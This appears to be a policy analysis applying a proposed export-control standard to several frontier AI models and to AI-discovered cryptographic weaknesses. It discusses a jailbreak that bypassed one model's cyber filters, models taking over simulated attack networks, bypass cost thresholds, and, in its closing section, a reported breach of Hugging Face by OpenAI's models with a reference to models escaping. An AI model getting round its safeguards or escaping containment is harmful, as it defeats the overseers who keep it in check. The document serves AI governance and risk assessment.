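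Suppose testers had used the jailbreak to run Fable 5 on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Commerce could have presumed a material difference if Fable 5 had finished it 7 times in 10, but not if it had finished 6 times, because GPT-5.5 would then have been exactly half as successful. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 6 from 7 reliably, so a close result should lead to more tests.

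Even with 7 successes, Commerce would have had to consider milder measures. Anthropic's filters already sent flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the company might have sent every security request there while it trained the new classifier. If it had refused to try, as David Sacks alleged, a 14-day suspension would have been easier to defend.

The jailbreak did not affect Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters to bypass. Its main safeguard was user vetting. Under the draft standard, Commerce would have needed evidence that a particular partner was misusing or leaking its access, and could then have required Anthropic to remove that partner.

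### GPT-5.6 in late June

Whether the clause applies to GPT-5.6 depends on what officials told OpenAI in private. They asked the company to begin with a limited preview. Under part 4, that request was a restriction only if they also raised the prospect of an order, and no public record shows that they did. But they may not have needed to, because the request came two weeks after the Anthropic letter. Part 4 would not cover an unspoken threat. Requiring officials to record each request and its reasons would help a little.

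This gap may matter more than any other part of the clause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but names no sources or models. If the account is right, officials make most of their decisions about models before any formal order exists.

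If Commerce had tried to issue an order for GPT-5.6, the result would have depended on which capability level Congress used to set the list of dangerous tasks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattack, one level below Critical. A list based on High would have included the model's abilities, but one based on Critical probably would not have. Sol later failed on Zero Energy, the hardest British test network, which supports OpenAI's rating, but officials in June had to decide without that result.

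They did have OpenAI's own account of what the model could do. The public doesn't know what in that account worried them, or whether they compared Sol with other models. FAR.AI found in July that Sol's safeguards held, which makes an order look unjustified in hindsight. The preview delayed OpenAI by less than two weeks, but a small burden would not have been enough, because the clause requires all four findings.

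### Kimi K3 after its weights were public

Anyone can test Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose weights Moonshot AI published in July, so officials could easily determine what it can do. Its safeguards deserve almost no credit, as with any open model.

The clause would still rule out a restriction. Commerce can't recall a copy in Moscow, so an American order would leave attackers about as capable as before. This would be true even if K3 were the most dangerous model in the world. The main unknown is how many attackers depend on American companies to run K3. If most of them rented American servers and had no alternative, a control on hosting K3 could make a material difference. That seems unlikely, because other countries rent out computing power too.

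Under (b), Commerce also could not restrict an American model that is no better than K3 at the dangerous task, because attackers would still have K3. Moonshot could therefore end an American control by publishing a stronger model. Some officials would hate this result, but by then the control would be keeping very little from attackers while still burdening American customers.

### GPT-6.2 Astra after the December results

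GPT-6.2 Astra has the best-documented dangerous ability of the four models. With its safeguards off, it took over Zero Energy in every run, which would satisfy (a) if the public list specified only automatic defences.

Added risk is probable but not established. GPT-6 Astra also beat the range, so Commerce would have to consider both models together. The British testers have not yet tested models from Anthropic, Google or the Chinese laboratories on the range. If a Chinese open model could also take over Zero Energy, a restriction would achieve little. Sol's failure makes it less likely that one could, since open models usually trail the best closed ones by months.

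The decision depends on how well the public version's safeguards work, which the range results don't measure. Gray Swan's estimate of a 1.4 percent success rate per attempt is for chemical weapons. Commerce should therefore have testers attack the public version and see how far they get on a similar network. If they got through for a few thousand dollars, (c) would be met.

Commerce would then have to try something milder than a shutdown. It could require OpenAI to limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers until the company repaired the filters. OpenAI planned to start with a similar limit when it announced the first Astra model's release in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

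A control on exporting the weights would be easier to justify today. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards, so Commerce wouldn't have to wait for a jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's weights, so the control would affect it little unless it runs the model in foreign data centres or has foreign engineers working on the weights. An exemption could cover both cases.

### The cryptography findings of November and December

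In all four cases, the danger comes from someone using a model to do harm. The cryptography findings differ because a mathematical discovery can remain dangerous after everyone has lost access to the model that produced it.

Two sets of findings are easy to confuse. Anthropic published one and has kept the other secret.

#### The published papers

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems. Several of the new American standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

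Anthropic had published attacks before. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at this work, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

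On November 30 Anthropic released papers on lattices. The main one gives a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. This is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers hoped for.

Although the computation the attack requires grows slowly, the attack is still impractical at the size people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, calculated that attacking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and add components for extra security, so the attack's growth rate does not translate directly into a break. CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack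 soon (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

These papers would give Commerce no reason to restrict a model. They describe no attack that anyone can carry out, and publication helps defenders choose stronger systems.

#### The secret findings

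The second set concerns cryptography that people use now. On December 2 the NSA, the national cyber director's office and CISA announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Kobie (2026) reported in *Confused by warnings?* that the NSA took a more serious view than the one in the joint statement it had signed.

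Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule.

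Neither statement names an algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's expression of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work. The public therefore doesn't know which systems are weak, what resources an attack would take or whether it needs a quantum computer.

#### The reported pause

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. According to its two unnamed sources, Google's work nearly stopped in November. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA has also proposed that sensitive work require security clearances, that it see significant findings first, and that commercial users be limited in what they can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would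 be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The extent of the pause is uncertain. VandeHei also reports a request but says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a request. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on December 8.

#### Where the clause fits

The clause fits the proposed limits on commercial users fairly well. Congress could add "finding a practical attack on widely used cryptography" to the list of dangerous tasks. Testers could then give a model a cryptographic scheme with a known but unpublished weakness, see whether it finds the weakness, and try to get past its filters. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening such filters. Commerce would have to consider this milder measure before restricting a whole model.

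"Reliably" is the wrong word for this danger, though, because a codebreaker needs to find a method only once, unlike a hacker who needs a tool that works repeatedly to break into 1,000 networks. If a model succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 independent attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

The clause doesn't fit a pause on research inside a laboratory. When an American researcher runs an unreleased model on the company's own servers, nothing is exported or released, and no customer uses the model remotely. Foreign staff are a partial exception, because export law may treat their access as an export. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers' own work could be classified, so that they could no longer read it. Under an access rule, officials would weigh that loss, but the rule has no test for whether the research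 should continue.

The draft standard fits the findings themselves worst. Restricting a model does nothing about a method that someone has already written down. Repairing the model wouldn't make the method safe either, so the standard's condition for ending a control makes no sense here. A secret method stops being dangerous once defenders have replaced the weak systems, and there is no reason to keep it secret once someone else publishes it.

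#### A separate rule for discoveries

The standard needs a rule for disclosing findings. Officials could ask a laboratory to withhold a method only if it breaks a widely used system at a cost some attacker could pay, and only while defenders are using the time to replace that system. The rule should set a date to review whether the method should stay secret. Mid-2027 would be sensible for the December findings, because Anthropic and OpenAI should have migrated their own systems by then, though many hospitals and small companies will take longer. A compulsory rule would restrict what researchers may publish, so it would face stronger free-speech objections than a control on a hosted model.

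Secrecy also has practical limits. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic briefed on the lattice work, posted a hash of the main paper's title, a code that doesn't reveal the title but lets people check guesses. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) recounts that someone then guessed the title with the help of Gemini and Fable. Knowing the title isn't the same as knowing the method, but even a warning to defenders can reveal useful information. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred a possible attack on common elliptic curves from which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. The attack would not need a quantum computer. Nobody has confirmed this inference.

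Whether to pause the research is harder to decide. The best argument for a pause is that China can't steal a discovery nobody has made, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear such theft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks the government is right to decide how this work proceeds. But Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a long pause could let a Chinese laboratory find the weaknesses first.

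Pausing only research into attacks on the old systems might be worth it for a few months, since the government has already told organisations to replace them. A pause on all cryptography research is much harder to defend because it would also stop the laboratories from testing the replacements. The review group wants them to do more of that testing and report which systems resisted attack. The proposal to give the NSA a first look is a problem for a different reason, which is that an agency whose work includes breaking codes would learn of new attacks before most defenders did.

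### Errors the clause would still permit

No wording removes every mistake, and most changes that prevent one kind make the other more likely.

| Mistake | Cause in the clause | Change of wording | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless restriction after a false alarm | A 14-day order needs only adequate evidence | Require completed tests of rival models before any order | A working attack tool stays available during the tests |
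| Needless restriction of a well-protected model | "Determined" has no spending limit, and testers with enough money may break anything | Count only bypasses that cost less than $10,000 | Foreign intelligence services can spend more |
| Missed danger from rare successes | "Reliably" leaves out a model that usually fails | Set a maximum average cost per success | Officials could restrict weak models that succeed only through many cheap attempts |
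| Missed danger from gradual progress | "Materially" compares a model with today's tools | Compare it with the tools of a fixed earlier date | Officials could restrict a model that adds nothing to what attackers have now |
| Missed danger of a new kind | The public list covers only known tasks | Add "or a comparably dangerous task" | Officials regain much of their present discretion |
| Missed danger inside a laboratory | The clause covers only export, release and remote use | Add "or internal use" | Officials could stop the research and testing that find dangers early |

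In most cases, cost per success is a good replacement for "reliably". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. A model that succeeded once in 100 runs at that price would cost about $16,800 per success, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Under a rule requiring five successes in ten attempts, the same model would count as harmless. However, cost per success doesn't account for the fact that failed attempts on a real network may alert the defenders.

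The clause would not have covered the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The breach is a reason someone might want to extend the clause to internal use, but giving the commerce secretary control over internal use would turn an export law into a general licensing system for AI research. A duty to contain unreleased models and stop them when they escape would fit better in a domestic safety law.

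Congress can word the standard differently for different kinds of access. A developer can switch off a hosted model later, so the stricter requirements suit it. Commerce would have to show a bypass at a realistic cost, and finish comparing the model with its rivals before issuing any order that lasts more than a few days. Nobody can recall published weights, so when a developer is about to publish them, Congress should accept more needless delays by dropping the limit on the bypass's cost and letting Commerce hold the release until testing is complete.
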